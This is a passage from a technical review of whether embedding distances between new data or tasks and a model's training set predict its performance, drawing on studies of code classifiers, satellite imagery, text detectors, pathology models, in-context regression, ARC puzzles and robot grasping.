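Constructed splits can show that performance falls with distance when the labelling rules and measuring equipment stay the same. Natural shifts often change these as well. Suppose a model's performance falls by 5 percentage points for every 0.1 of extra distance on constructed splits. The predicted drop on a new dataset with an extra distance of 0.2 is then 10 points. But if half of that distance comes from a new background that the model ignores, the change in inputs lowers performance by only 5 points. If the people labelling the new data also follow different rules, and this lowers measured performance by another 8 points, the actual drop is 13. The prediction is off by only 3 points because its two errors partly cancel.

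In the brain-scan study, Gifford and colleagues recorded responses to the artificial images in a separate session, so a drop in performance could reflect the new session as well as the new images. When they also used separate sessions for the in-distribution test, its score fell by 6.5%, while the OOD score changed by only 0.18%. The original comparison had therefore overstated how much the unfamiliar images reduced performance. Madan and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the training and test photographs for each split from the same session.

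Experimenters also choose how widely their splits vary, and this affects the correlation. If distance and performance have a Pearson correlation of −0.8 over a wide range of shifts, halving the spread of distances weakens it to about −0.55, even if the underlying relation and the noise stay the same. Natural datasets may all lie at similar distances, in which case a correlation from extreme splits would overstate how well distance predicts performance on them. The relation can largely disappear when no one has controlled the shift. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) reports that distance to the nearest training task was usually an unreliable predictor of success on the visual puzzles of the ARC benchmark.

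## Evidence from naturally occurring shifts

When a model is applied to data from a new hospital, continent or software project, many features of its inputs change at once. Ievtushenko and colleagues' study of C and C++ code is the most detailed test of the one-sided nearest-neighbour distance under such conditions. They chose which projects, dates and kinds of fix to withhold from training, but the differences between these groups arose in real software. Evidence from other fields mostly concerns other distances, and some of it supports the opposite conclusion.

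### Falling accuracy and a weak ranking of errors

The main classifier in the code study, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, correctly labelled 61.4% of the test functions as flawed or fixed, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the ten distance bins that Ievtushenko and colleagues formed, the classifier's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 47.9%, and the share of fixed functions it wrongly labelled as flawed rose from 16.7% to 63.1%. However, distance predicted individual errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.593.

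The two end bins make the relation look stronger than it is for most functions. Accuracy was 71.6% in the nearest three bins together and 53.4% in the farthest four, a gap of 18 points instead of 35. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply about 62% in the middle three bins, which is enough to work out roughly what the AUROC should be:

| Bins | Accuracy | Share of all correct answers | Share of all errors |
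|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest three | 71.6% | 35% | 22% |
| Middle three | 62% | 30% | 30% |
| Farthest four | 53.4% | 35% | 48% |

If we pick one error and one correct answer at random, the error comes from a farther group than the correct answer 42% of the time, the same group 33% of the time and a nearer group 25% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.59. The farthest group contains nearly half of the errors but also more than a third of the correct answers.

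The dataset's paired design makes individual errors especially hard to rank by distance, because a flawed function and its fixed version usually lie at similar distances from the training set. If the classifier gives both the same answer, one answer is right and the other wrong. The reported results imply that this happened in about 64% of pairs, and that these pairs account for roughly five-sixths of all errors. Distance might rank errors better in a dataset without such pairs.

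A two-class task also limits the AUROC, because a classifier that guesses is right half the time. Suppose this classifier classified some functions perfectly and guessed on the rest. To reach its actual error rate of 38.6%, it would have to guess on 77% of functions. A score that identified exactly those functions would have an AUROC of only 0.69.

Ievtushenko and colleagues also used distance to rank the errors of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much larger language model that they had fine-tuned on the same functions. Its accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest bin to 53.9% in the farthest, and the AUROC was 0.556. These distances came from the original CodeBERT, so both the evaluated model and the embedding differed from the first test, and either change could explain the weaker result.

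### Later flaws and unseen projects

The relation between distance and accuracy also depends on the kind of shift. Flaws disclosed in 2024 lay farthest from the training set, but the classifier did worse on functions from projects it had never seen:

| | Later flaws | New projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.705 | about 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 57.4% | 51.7% |
| Fixed functions wrongly flagged | 39.7% | 50.7% |
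| Flawed functions missed | 45.5% | 45.9% |
| Pairs with both functions right | 19.8% | 18.9% |

The 39.7% and 45.9% can be calculated from the other figures because each group has equal numbers of flawed and fixed functions. The distances come from the original CodeBERT and the accuracies from the fine-tuned version.

The groups contain only about 121 and 148 pairs, so the 5.7-point difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points. The evidence that new projects are harder is therefore only suggestive, and there is no sign that the more distant group is harder. The difference comes almost entirely from false alarms on fixed functions, because the classifier missed nearly the same share of flaws in both groups.

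On in-distribution data, the classifier got both functions right in 39.5% of pairs. Ievtushenko and colleagues compare these shares with a chance level of 25% and conclude that the classifier systematically misjudges the fix under shift. That chance level assumes that the two guesses are independent. A classifier that guesses but gives near-identical functions the same answer would get no pair fully right, so a share below 25% doesn't show that the classifier is worse than guessing.

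They also conclude that high distance is "necessary but not sufficient" for severe degradation. The comparison of later flaws and new projects supports the second part. It can't establish the first, because all three shifted groups lay far from the training set. The study had no nearby shifted group in which accuracy could have collapsed. Its results for different kinds of flaw also show that accuracy can be low at a moderate distance:

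| Kind of flaw | Average distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 0.546 | 72.2% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 0.557 | 66.9% |
| General memory-buffer errors | 0.566 | 59.6% |
| Use after free | 0.566 | 54.2% |
| Copying without a size check | 0.595 | 67.1% |
| Double free | 0.655 | 55.7% |
| Null-pointer dereference | 0.659 | 60.0% |

The classifier was least accurate on "use after free", in which a program uses memory it has already released. The average distance for this flaw was slightly below the test set's average of about 0.58, and the training set contained 1,636 examples of it. Across the seven kinds of flaw, the Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy is about −0.4, which could easily arise by chance with so few points.

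Ievtushenko and colleagues attribute the poor result to the flaw itself. Whether memory is still valid depends on when the program released it and which other variables refer to it. A short excerpt may not show this, and they had cut long functions down to the changed lines and up to eight lines of context around them.

"Use after free" may be just as hard in-distribution, in which case its low accuracy is not degradation and doesn't contradict the claim of necessity. The published breakdown combines in-distribution and shifted functions, so it can't be used to test this. It does show that a moderate distance does not guarantee acceptable accuracy.

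### Closeness to the wrong class

To explain why new projects caused so many false alarms, Ievtushenko and colleagues examined how functions had shifted relative to the average embeddings of the flawed and the fixed training functions. Fixed functions from new projects were the only fixed group closer to the flawed average, by just 0.016. In their account, unfamiliar conventions, macros and programming interfaces move these functions towards flawed training examples, while later code moves away from both classes.

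Suppose a repaired function starts at distance 0.5 from the nearest repaired training example and 0.7 from the nearest flawed one. One shift changes these distances to 0.7 and 0.9, and another changes them to 0.75 and 0.6. The nearest-neighbour distance therefore rises to 0.7 under the first shift and 0.6 under the second. An error is more likely under the second shift, despite the smaller distance, because only that shift moves the function closer to the wrong class.

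The researchers tested this account by sorting the fixed functions by how close they were to flawed training examples relative to fixed ones, using ten neighbours from each class. The share of false alarms rose from 9.4% in the lowest tenth to 58.8% in the highest.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test included only fixed functions, for which every verdict of "flawed" is an error. Closeness to flawed examples may predict that verdict whether it is right or wrong. The embeddings also come from the classifier, which Ievtushenko and colleagues had trained to place functions of the same class close together. A user who doesn't know which functions are fixed can't use closeness to flawed examples to tell a false alarm from a correct warning.

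Language researchers had already found that the effect of closeness depends on the neighbour's label. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, introduced InsSim, the average cosine similarity between a test example and its five nearest training examples, which equals one minus their average cosine distance. They designed it to measure how much standard test sets overlap with their training sets, so most of their results concern in-distribution data.

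The study fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on eight classification datasets and measured similarity with general-purpose sentence embeddings. It then split the test examples by whether their nearest training example had the same label. The table gives the model's accuracy on the least similar and most similar 30% of each group.

| Dataset | Same label: least similar | Same label: most similar | Different label: least similar | Different label: most similar |
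|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | 73.5% | 80.2% | 79.2% | 77.2% |
| ANLI (adversarial inference) | 63.5% | 67.2% | 60.3% | 49.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | 92.5% | 93.3% | 89.4% | 86.4% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.5% | 92.8% | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| TweetEval (sentiment) | 96.3% | 98.1% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 97.6% | 99.5% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| AG News (topics) | 98.2% | 98.5% | 73.2% | 65.5% |
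| IMDb (sentiment) | 95.7% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

When the labels matched, accuracy was higher for the more similar examples in all eight datasets. When they differed, accuracy was lower for the more similar examples in five of the eight, by up to 11 points. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that the model generalises too readily from the nearest training example.

A shift can make such mismatches more common, so that closeness to the training set is a less reliable sign that the nearest neighbour has the right label. In a separate test with the same kind of embedding, copying the label of the nearest SST-2 training sentence gave the right sentiment for 78.9% of SST-2 test sentences and 69.9% of IMDb reviews. Both datasets concern films, and chance accuracy is about 50% on both.

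### Transfer between regions in satellite images

The code and language results mostly concern single examples or small groups. Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues compared whole datasets in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Performance under Geographic Distribution Shifts* (2025). Their main dataset was about 200,000 satellite images from FMoW-WILDS, showing 62 kinds of building and land use. They divided the images into Asia, Europe, Africa, the Americas and Oceania, trained a model on each region, and tested each model on the other four.

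They measured three distances between regions, none of which is a nearest-neighbour distance:

- **Average cosine distance:** the mean over all pairs of embeddings from the two regions.
- **Wasserstein distance:** an approximation that is faster to compute, with cosine distance as the cost of moving mass.
- **Geographic distance:** the average distance between image locations along the Earth's surface.

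The embeddings came from three image networks and from SatCLIP, a model that predicts image features from longitude and latitude alone. With SatCLIP, researchers can estimate the shift before collecting images of the new region.

Larger cosine and Wasserstein distances were correlated with larger losses in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call the correlations moderate, but the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.27, so none met the usual threshold of 0.05. If each p-value comes from the 20 possible transfers between five regions, the correlations were only about 0.26 to 0.34 in absolute value. There was a weak trend toward smaller losses at larger geographic distances.

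The trend also appeared when the land was divided by vegetation and climate instead of by continent, and on a second dataset, MOSAIKS, where the task was to predict percentage forest cover. These results offer some support, but the paper doesn't give correlation coefficients for them.

Differences in training set size probably weaken the correlation. Oceania had 4,040 training images and the Americas 55,361. Models trained on Oceania transferred badly to the other regions, while transfer to Oceania was comparatively easy. The distances in this study are symmetric, so they can't capture this asymmetry. The one-sided nearest-neighbour distance could capture some of it, but the study didn't test this.

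The size of the loss also depended on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared each transferred model with a model trained on the target region, not with its own in-distribution results. After further training on a few images per class from Oceania, a model from the Americas scored 6.13% higher than one trained on Oceania's full training set, while a model from Africa scored 38.56% lower. A larger Oceania training set would probably have made both figures worse without changing the distance between the regions' typical images.

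### Distant texts that are easier to detect

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found a correlation of the opposite sign in *Detecting the Machine*. They trained five detectors to distinguish human answers from ChatGPT's, then tested them on text from five other language models. For each detector, they measured how far the AUROC for telling AI text from human text fell compared with its value on ChatGPT's text.

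To measure shift, they took embeddings from DeBERTa, a language model, reduced them to 64 dimensions and fitted a normal distribution to each source of text. They then computed the Wasserstein distance, the Fréchet distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. The comparisons used only these fitted distributions, not nearest neighbours. The Spearman correlations with the drop were:

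| Distance | HC3 questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −0.298 | −0.443 |
| Wasserstein | −0.369 | −0.322 |
| Fréchet | −0.369 | −0.322 |

HC3 is a collection of questions from several fields, and ELI5 contains requests for simple explanations from the website Reddit. All six correlations are negative, so text farther from ChatGPT's tended to cause a smaller drop. The results for the detector based on BERT, an older language model, show the pattern on HC3:

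| Source of text | KL divergence | Wasserstein | Drop in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.471 | 0.682 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.741 | 0.633 | 0.033 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.019 | 0.934 | 0.006 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.105 | 0.822 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.015 | 0.808 | 0.023 |

The study provides only weak evidence for a negative relation, and better evidence against a strong positive one. Only the KL result on ELI5 was statistically significant (p = 0.027), and that p-value was calculated as if the 25 combinations of detector and language model were independent, although they share only five distances for each set of questions. Each model also supplied only 200 answers per set, which is few for estimating how 64 dimensions vary together.

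Baidya and colleagues propose that text close to ChatGPT's confuses the detectors, but a detector trained on ChatGPT should recognise similar text easily. A simpler explanation is that difficulty depends on how close the text is to human writing, which the distance from ChatGPT doesn't measure. Suppose human text lies at 0 on a single axis, ChatGPT's at 10 and the detector's boundary at 5. Text from a model at 7 is only 3 units from ChatGPT's but is harder to detect because it is closer to the boundary, while text from a model at 16 is 6 units away and is easier to detect than ChatGPT's. Baidya and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

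### Alarms when accuracy holds

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested whether a nearest-neighbour distance could warn of lost accuracy in TabPFN and TabICL. These pretrained models take a labelled table and new rows as input, and predict the new rows' labels without further training. The 14 datasets included ordinary tables as well as images and texts that other models had turned into embeddings.

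The researchers ran each detector on batches of 128 examples, with a threshold that produced false alarms on 5% of in-distribution batches. They classed a shift as benign if accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 points, a margin that allows for sampling error. The table shows how often the nearest-neighbour distance raised an alarm. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Dataset | Drop in accuracy (points) | Batches with an alarm |
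|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | −9.4 | 100% |
| Diabetes (readmission) | −2.3 | 100% |
| Amazon (reviews) | 1.5 | 22% |
| Credit (default) | 2.8 | 100% |
| Folktables (income) | 3.1 | 77% |
| Bank (marketing) | 4.4 | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | 4.5 | 100% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 7.4 | 0% missed, 100% alarms |
| Camelyon17 (pathology) | 8.9 | 95% |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 11.6 | 97% |
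| CIFAR-10.1 (small photographs) | 12.4 | 10% |
| UCI Heart (disease) | 15.6 | 99% |
| PACS (photographs and drawings) | 27.9 | 100% |
| Covertype (forest types) | 83.5 | 100% |

The alarm rate averaged 86% for both the seven benign shifts and the seven harmful ones. The distance missed most batches of CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the style of CIFAR-10, although accuracy fell by 12.4 points. Bank and CelebA are borderline cases, since their accuracy drops were just under the limit. But on Adult and Diabetes, every batch triggered an alarm even though accuracy rose.

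Other detectors had the same problem. Twelve of the 15 existing methods in the comparison raised an alarm on every Adult batch. One based on MMD did so for five of the seven benign shifts.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the Adult result by noting that the shifted data describe women, fewer of whom had high incomes in this dataset. A model that tends to predict "low income" is therefore right more often, so this shift makes the task easier even though the inputs differ from the training data.

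These alarm rates show whether the distance exceeded its normal range, but not by how much. A user could set a higher threshold based on past shifts that had caused real losses. The experiment shows that a detectable shift is a poor sign of harm, but it doesn't show whether the size of the distance would have ranked the 14 drops correctly.

The size of the shift was also misleading in a study of tumour detection, *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026). The study used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two each had a different scanner. The model, PathGen-CLIP, classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of two short descriptions, one of tumour tissue and one of normal tissue.

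The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital and measured MMD, the Wasserstein distance, the Mahalanobis distance and the performance of a classifier trained to tell new images from reference images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far data lie from the reference average, relative to how much the reference data vary in each direction. The researchers divided each result by the corresponding value for in-distribution batches.

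| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
| Change in AUROC for tumours | about −0.25 | about +0.03 to +0.05 |

Both hospitals looked very different from the reference, but the model did worse only at Hospital 4, which was the nearer of the two by Mahalanobis distance. The predicted probabilities for tumour and normal images moved towards 0.5 and overlapped at Hospital 4, but remained well separated at Hospital 5. The 40 batches show that a large shift can be harmless, but they come from only two hospitals, so they do not show how often this happens.

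### Why distance has no sign

Guan and Zhou call input shift an "unsigned" measure. A performance drop can be positive, zero or negative, while a distance only measures how far the data have moved. A distance below the in-distribution baseline means that the new data lie unusually close to the training set, but the model will not necessarily perform better on them.

Nguyen and colleagues make this precise for accuracy. Let $r(x,y)$ be the density of an input and its correct answer in the new data, divided by their density in the in-distribution data. Then

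$$\text{drop in accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in-dist}}\big[(r(x,y)-1)\,e(x,y)\big],$$

where $e(x,y)$ is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Cases that the model gets right contribute nothing to the sum. Accuracy falls if the shift makes the model's mistakes more common, and rises if it makes them rarer.

For example, suppose a model gets one type of input wrong and two types right, and consider three shifts that each move 20% of the data from one type to another:

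| | Wrong | Right, type A | Right, type B | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 40% | 40% | |
| First shift | 40% | 20% | 40% | −20 points |
| Second shift | 0% | 60% | 40% | +20 points |
| Third shift | 20% | 60% | 20% | none |

If the three types are equally far apart in the embedding space, the Wasserstein distance is the same for all three shifts. The one-sided nearest-neighbour distance can be zero for all these shifts, since only the proportions change.

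The formula applies only where the in-distribution data have some density. Outside that region, accuracy depends on whether the model happens to extrapolate correctly. The nearest-neighbour distance measures how far outside new examples fall, but an example that moves a given distance can cross a class boundary or go farther into the correct class.

A relation fitted to past distances and performance drops will therefore hold for a new shift only if that shift affects the model in a similar way. At Hospital 4, a Mahalanobis distance of 130 times normal accompanied a performance drop of 0.25. A straight line through zero, fitted to that hospital alone, would predict a drop of about 0.52 at Hospital 5, where performance improved slightly.

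## Evidence on new tasks

A shift in the data usually changes only a model's inputs, but a new task can change what the model has to predict, for example from whether a film review is favourable to whether it mentions an actor. To predict performance on such a task, researchers measure how far the whole task is from the training tasks. They can represent a task by the embeddings of its examples or by a single vector, and each choice discards different information.

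### A task as a set or as one vector

If each task is a set of example embeddings, the general formula applies unchanged. *Toward Controllable Catalyst Inverse Design via Large-Scale Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) uses it this way to compare datasets of catalyst structures. Each structure's score is its mean Euclidean distance to the five nearest structures in the training data ($k=5$). The paper uses these distances to measure shift between the datasets, not to forecast error.

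The single-vector version measures the distance from the new task's vector to the nearest of $T$ training-task vectors:

$$d_{\text{task}}=\min_{t=1,\dots,T}\lVert v_{\text{new}}-v_t\rVert.$$

Averaging a task's examples into one vector discards the spread within the task. Suppose a training task has half its examples at 0 and half at 10 on a single axis, so its vector is 5. A new task with every example at 5 has a vector distance of 0, although each of its examples is 5 away from the nearest training example. If every example is at 0 instead, the vector distance is 5, although the training task contains identical examples.

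The set version keeps the spread but usually leaves out the answers. If the two questions about film reviews use the same reviews, the distance between their inputs is zero. The set version also mixes examples from different training tasks. If half of a new task's examples resemble task A and half resemble task B, every example has a close match, even though no training task resembles the new one as a whole.

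*Task2Vec* (2019) represents a task, including its labels, as a single vector that measures how strongly a fixed network's predictions on the task depend on each of the network's weights. In a set of species-recognition tasks, the cosine distance between these vectors correlated well with how closely the species are related. However, according to the paper, a symmetric distance is ill-suited to choosing a model for a new task, because a model trained on a broad task may work on a narrow one even when a model trained on the narrow task fails on the broad one. *Task2Vec* therefore also includes an asymmetric distance that corrects for a task's complexity.

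Vectors of this kind require labelled examples of the new task, so they lose one of the main advantages of a distance between inputs. Embedding a written description of the task avoids the need for labels but can miss important differences between tasks. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates practice tasks for AI agents in business software, reports that distance between embedded descriptions was a poor proxy for task diversity. The descriptions share a template, and the tasks differ mainly in which of 750 software tools they involve.

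There is little direct evidence on the set version. Searches for Chamfer distance by name found no study that computes the one-sided form between new and training tasks and compares it with performance, so there are no tested values of $k$ or correlations to report. Kambhatla and colleagues covered eleven language tasks but compared each one only with its own training data. Most of the evidence on new tasks therefore concerns single vectors or physical distances.

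### Linear regression from examples in a prompt

Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, tested the single-vector version in a very simple setting for in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Each task is a unit vector $w$ of five numbers, and the correct answer for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$. They trained a small transformer on 20 tasks, with unlimited examples of each, and then tested it on new ones.

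Li and colleagues grouped the new tasks into four bands by Euclidean distance to the nearest training vector: 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.6, 0.6 to 1, and 1 to 2. The error was larger in the more distant bands. They call the distance highly predictive, but they present the result as a chart and give no correlation.

This setting favours the measure. The vector is the exact definition of the task, whereas an embedding might miss part of it. Distance also translates directly into error. Suppose the model answers as if the new task were the nearest training task, $w_t$. If the coordinates of $x$ are independent standard normal variables, the expected squared error is

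$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_{\text{new}}\cdot x-w_t\cdot x)^2\big]=\lVert w_{\text{new}}-w_t\rVert^2.$$

This strategy has an error of 0.04 at a distance of 0.2 and an error of 1 at a distance of 1, which is no better than always answering zero. A trained transformer doesn't necessarily use this strategy, but any model that is biased towards its training tasks will tend to do worse on tasks far from them.

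The bands also cover a wider range of distances than random tasks would. If the 20 training vectors point in random directions, about 96% of random new tasks lie between 0.2 and 1 from the nearest training vector, and only about 4% fall in the closest and farthest bands combined.

Choosing the nearest training task also makes more sense here than it does in general. Let $g(v)$ be the model's loss on the task with vector $v$, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Averaging the smoothness inequality over all the training tasks gives

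$$g(v_{\text{new}})\;\le\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(v_t)+\frac{L}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert v_{\text{new}}-v_t\rVert.$$

A bound that starts from the average training loss needs the average distance to the training tasks. *Task Attribute Distance for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) derives such a bound. For a single new task, the average distance equals the Wasserstein distance. The distance to the nearest training task is enough if the model does about equally well on every training task, which is likely after it has trained on unlimited examples of each.

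### When distance stops mattering

The relation between distance and error can disappear when the training tasks cover enough of the space. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained 12 transformers on similar regression tasks with ten-dimensional vectors of length 1. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one direction on the sphere, and the cap's half-angle ranged from 15 to 180 degrees across the models.

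With caps narrower than about 120 degrees, the error was low inside the cap and rose outside it. With wider caps, the error was low everywhere, including on tasks pointing in the opposite direction to the cap's centre. Adding noise to the answers raised the threshold to about 135 degrees.

A task in the opposite direction is 60 degrees from the edge of a 120-degree cap, a Euclidean distance of 1. At that distance, the model trained on the 120-degree cap still did well, while models trained on narrow caps did badly. The same distance can therefore correspond to different errors, even for the same kind of model and task.

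Goddard and colleagues found that the models with wide caps performed much like ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear relation. Least squares works equally well for every weight vector, so a model that has learned something like it should not do worse on distant tasks.

However, the training tasks had to cover most directions. A 120-degree cap contains about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions, so the model had to generalise only to the remaining 6%. In a separate set of 480 models trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, those trained on too few failed on new tasks even inside the cap. The strong relation that Li and colleagues found may depend on their having only 20 training tasks.

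The training method can also weaken the relation between distance and performance. *Hereditary Geometric Meta-RL* (2026) compares two agents that learn to navigate on a plane. One agent's regret (the reward lost relative to the best possible behaviour) rose steadily with distance to the closest training task. The other agent, which exploits symmetries between tasks, did well across the whole task space.

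*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) reports a controlled test in which language models still benefited less from training on 64 programming problems as the test problems became less similar to the training problems. The researchers set the levels of similarity themselves, so the test provides little evidence about whether an embedding distance would have ranked the problems correctly.

### Visual puzzles with unknown rules

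In the regression experiments, the researchers know every task's true vector, but a model has to learn a vector for each puzzle in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* uses VARC, an image model that learns a vector of 512 numbers for each of 400 training puzzles. For each of 400 test puzzles, the researchers froze the network and fitted only a new vector to the puzzle's example pairs. They then found the training puzzle whose vector was nearest by cosine distance.

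The researchers presented copies of training puzzles as if they were new. With the network frozen, the original vector was among the five nearest in 86.25% of cases. With VARC's standard procedure, which adjusts the network and the vector together, the figure was 6.5%, compared with 1.3% by chance, so distances from that procedure would have been almost meaningless.

Even with the better vectors, distance to the nearest training puzzle usually didn't reliably predict success. VARC often failed on very distant puzzles. Among the closest 10%, or about 40 puzzles, its result often matched its result on the nearest training puzzle, which is consistent with the smoothness bound. These patterns didn't extend to most of the other puzzles, and several alternative measures didn't strongly predict success either.

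The researchers don't report a correlation or success rates by distance. They suggest that many test puzzles follow rules absent from the training set, but they can't confirm this because ARC doesn't list its rules.

Another test suggests that nearest neighbours are less informative when they are farther away. The researchers matched each of 80 ARC test puzzles to its nearest neighbour in ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles organised around 16 concepts, and judged whether the neighbour's concept fitted the test puzzle. It fitted for 60% of the quarter of puzzles with the closest neighbours and for about 28% of the rest.

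Experiments with a simpler dataset give a reason why a close neighbour may not be enough. Each of its 121 rules moves a coloured cell by up to five places horizontally and five vertically. After training on moves that were only horizontal or only vertical, the model couldn't combine them. It failed even on moves such as one right and one up, which is a single step from two training moves.

Whether the model solved a new move depended on how the training moves were arranged, which distance to the single nearest task doesn't capture. The model usually solved a new move if at least two training moves shared its horizontal component and at least two shared its vertical component. With 33 training moves, three in each row and column of the grid of rules, it solved almost all the others.

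### Ball placements and saturated coverage

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured distance in physical space instead of between embeddings. A small robot arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, and the distance was from the ball to the nearest position of a green ball in the training demonstrations. Cowling trained four kinds of control model on 12 to 200 human demonstrations, then tested them on the same ten ball placements in 930 attempts. The task never changed, so these are new conditions for a familiar task.

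| | 12 demonstrations | 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance to nearest training ball | 25 mm | 5 mm |
| Largest distance | 60 mm | 11 mm |
| Spearman correlation of distance with success | −0.53 | +0.15 |

Cowling also reports a correlation of −0.63 (p = 0.053) for the distances at 12 demonstrations. Cowling appears to have calculated this from success rates pooled over all training sizes, so −0.53 is the fairer comparison with +0.15.

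The table suggests that once every placement has a close training example, the remaining differences in distance no longer affect success. Suppose the success rate is 90% up to a distance of 15 mm and then falls by one percentage point per millimetre. With 12 demonstrations, a ball 9 mm away has a 90% success rate and a ball 60 mm away has 45%. With 200 demonstrations, every ball is within 11 mm and has a 90% success rate, so any correlation between distance and success comes from chance or from other features of the placements. Measurement error also matters more at these short distances, because the placements shifted by a few millimetres between sessions.

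Short distances didn't guarantee success. With 200 demonstrations, one of the models, SmolVLA, succeeded in only 38% of attempts. In many of the failures, the arm never left its rest position. When the arm did move, the model succeeded 71% of the time.

Pooling the training sizes overstates how well distance predicts performance. Across the 50 combinations of placement and training size, the correlation between distance and performance was −0.65, but extra demonstrations both shorten the distances and improve the models. Within each training size, the correlation averaged −0.26 (p = 0.08).

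*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar range of safe distances in simulation. In this system, an AI agent positions a robot's gripper and then hands control to a learned model that grasps the object. The distance is between the gripper and the paths in that model's training data. In trials from new starting positions, the model succeeded at least 82.2% of the time in every distance group up to 40 mm, but only 59.1% of the time beyond 60 mm.

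For comparison, Fang and colleagues examined a system whose model had learned whole tasks. When its agent corrected the arm and called the model again, the gripper was on average 80.1 mm from the training paths, and 36.8% of those episodes succeeded. The earlier failures may have left the objects in awkward positions, so distance isn't the only possible explanation for the success rate.

Embedding distances can saturate in the same way. In the program-synthesis experiments, distance barely separated solved from unsolved programs when all the test programs lay close to the training set. But millimetres can't be converted into embedding distance, so the robot results don't show where an embedding distance would stop being informative.

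### Unfamiliar robot bodies

A new robot body changes a task more than a new ball position does. In *CROSSBFM*, Do, Phuong and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on two humanoid robots and tested it on a third. The encoder turns a robot's reference motion into vectors that direct its controller. In the table, 0% means the third robot did no better than with random vectors, and 100% means it did as well as with an encoder trained on all three robots.

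| Robot left out | Cosine similarity | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| M3 | 0.63 | 89.3% |
| N1 | 0.59 | 55.5% |
| T1 | 0.25 | 12.8% |

The similarity is between the encoder's predicted vectors and the correct ones, so it measures the encoder's error, not the distance from a new robot to its nearest training robot. Do and colleagues note that M3 and N1 have similar bodies, while T1 is smaller and has no close match among the three. This fits the idea that a nearby training task helps, but they didn't calculate a distance between bodies. Even the direct measure of error was only a rough guide to recovered performance, which differed by 34 points between M3 and N1 although their similarities differed by only 0.04.

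### Few tasks and weak statistics

With only three robots, the expected order would occur by chance one time in six. Most studies of new tasks also have too few data points, because each task contributes only one pair of distance and performance values. Testing more examples makes each task's score more precise but doesn't add tasks. The table shows how strong a Spearman correlation must be to reach the usual 5% significance level.

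| Number of independent tasks | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | none, even a perfect ranking falls short |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 24 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.10 |

*Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) reports distances to the nearest training task for only four disease-prediction tasks, too few for any ranking to be significant. Cowling had 930 attempts but only ten placements. The correlation of −0.53 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.87 to +0.15, and the correlation of +0.15 has one of −0.53 to +0.71. These intervals overlap so much that the change in correlation could be due to chance. The case for saturation rests more on how short the distances became than on the two correlations.

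*TabMF* reports a correlation of 0.933 from nine tasks. The sample is small, but even the low end of the approximate 95% confidence interval, 0.71 to 0.99, is a strong correlation. However, the result comes from shifts within each task, so it doesn't show that distance predicts performance when the shift is between different tasks.

Counting pairs of tasks can make a sample look larger than it is. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) uses 24 driving datasets, training a model on each and testing it on the other 23, which gives 552 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a correlation of about 0.08 would be significant. But every dataset appears in 46 pairs, so one unusual dataset affects many results. The threshold for 24 independent tasks, 0.41, is a safer guide.

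Large collections can also contain fewer distinct tasks than their size suggests. In the collection of business tasks in *AgentMercury*, the average similarity between two task texts was only 0.13, but the median similarity between a task and its nearest neighbour was 0.83, and for 8.3% of tasks this similarity was above 0.99. If such near-copies are divided between the training and test sets, the test copies will be close to the training data and probably easy to solve. The resulting correlation between distance and performance would be little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

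## Comparisons with other ways of predicting performance

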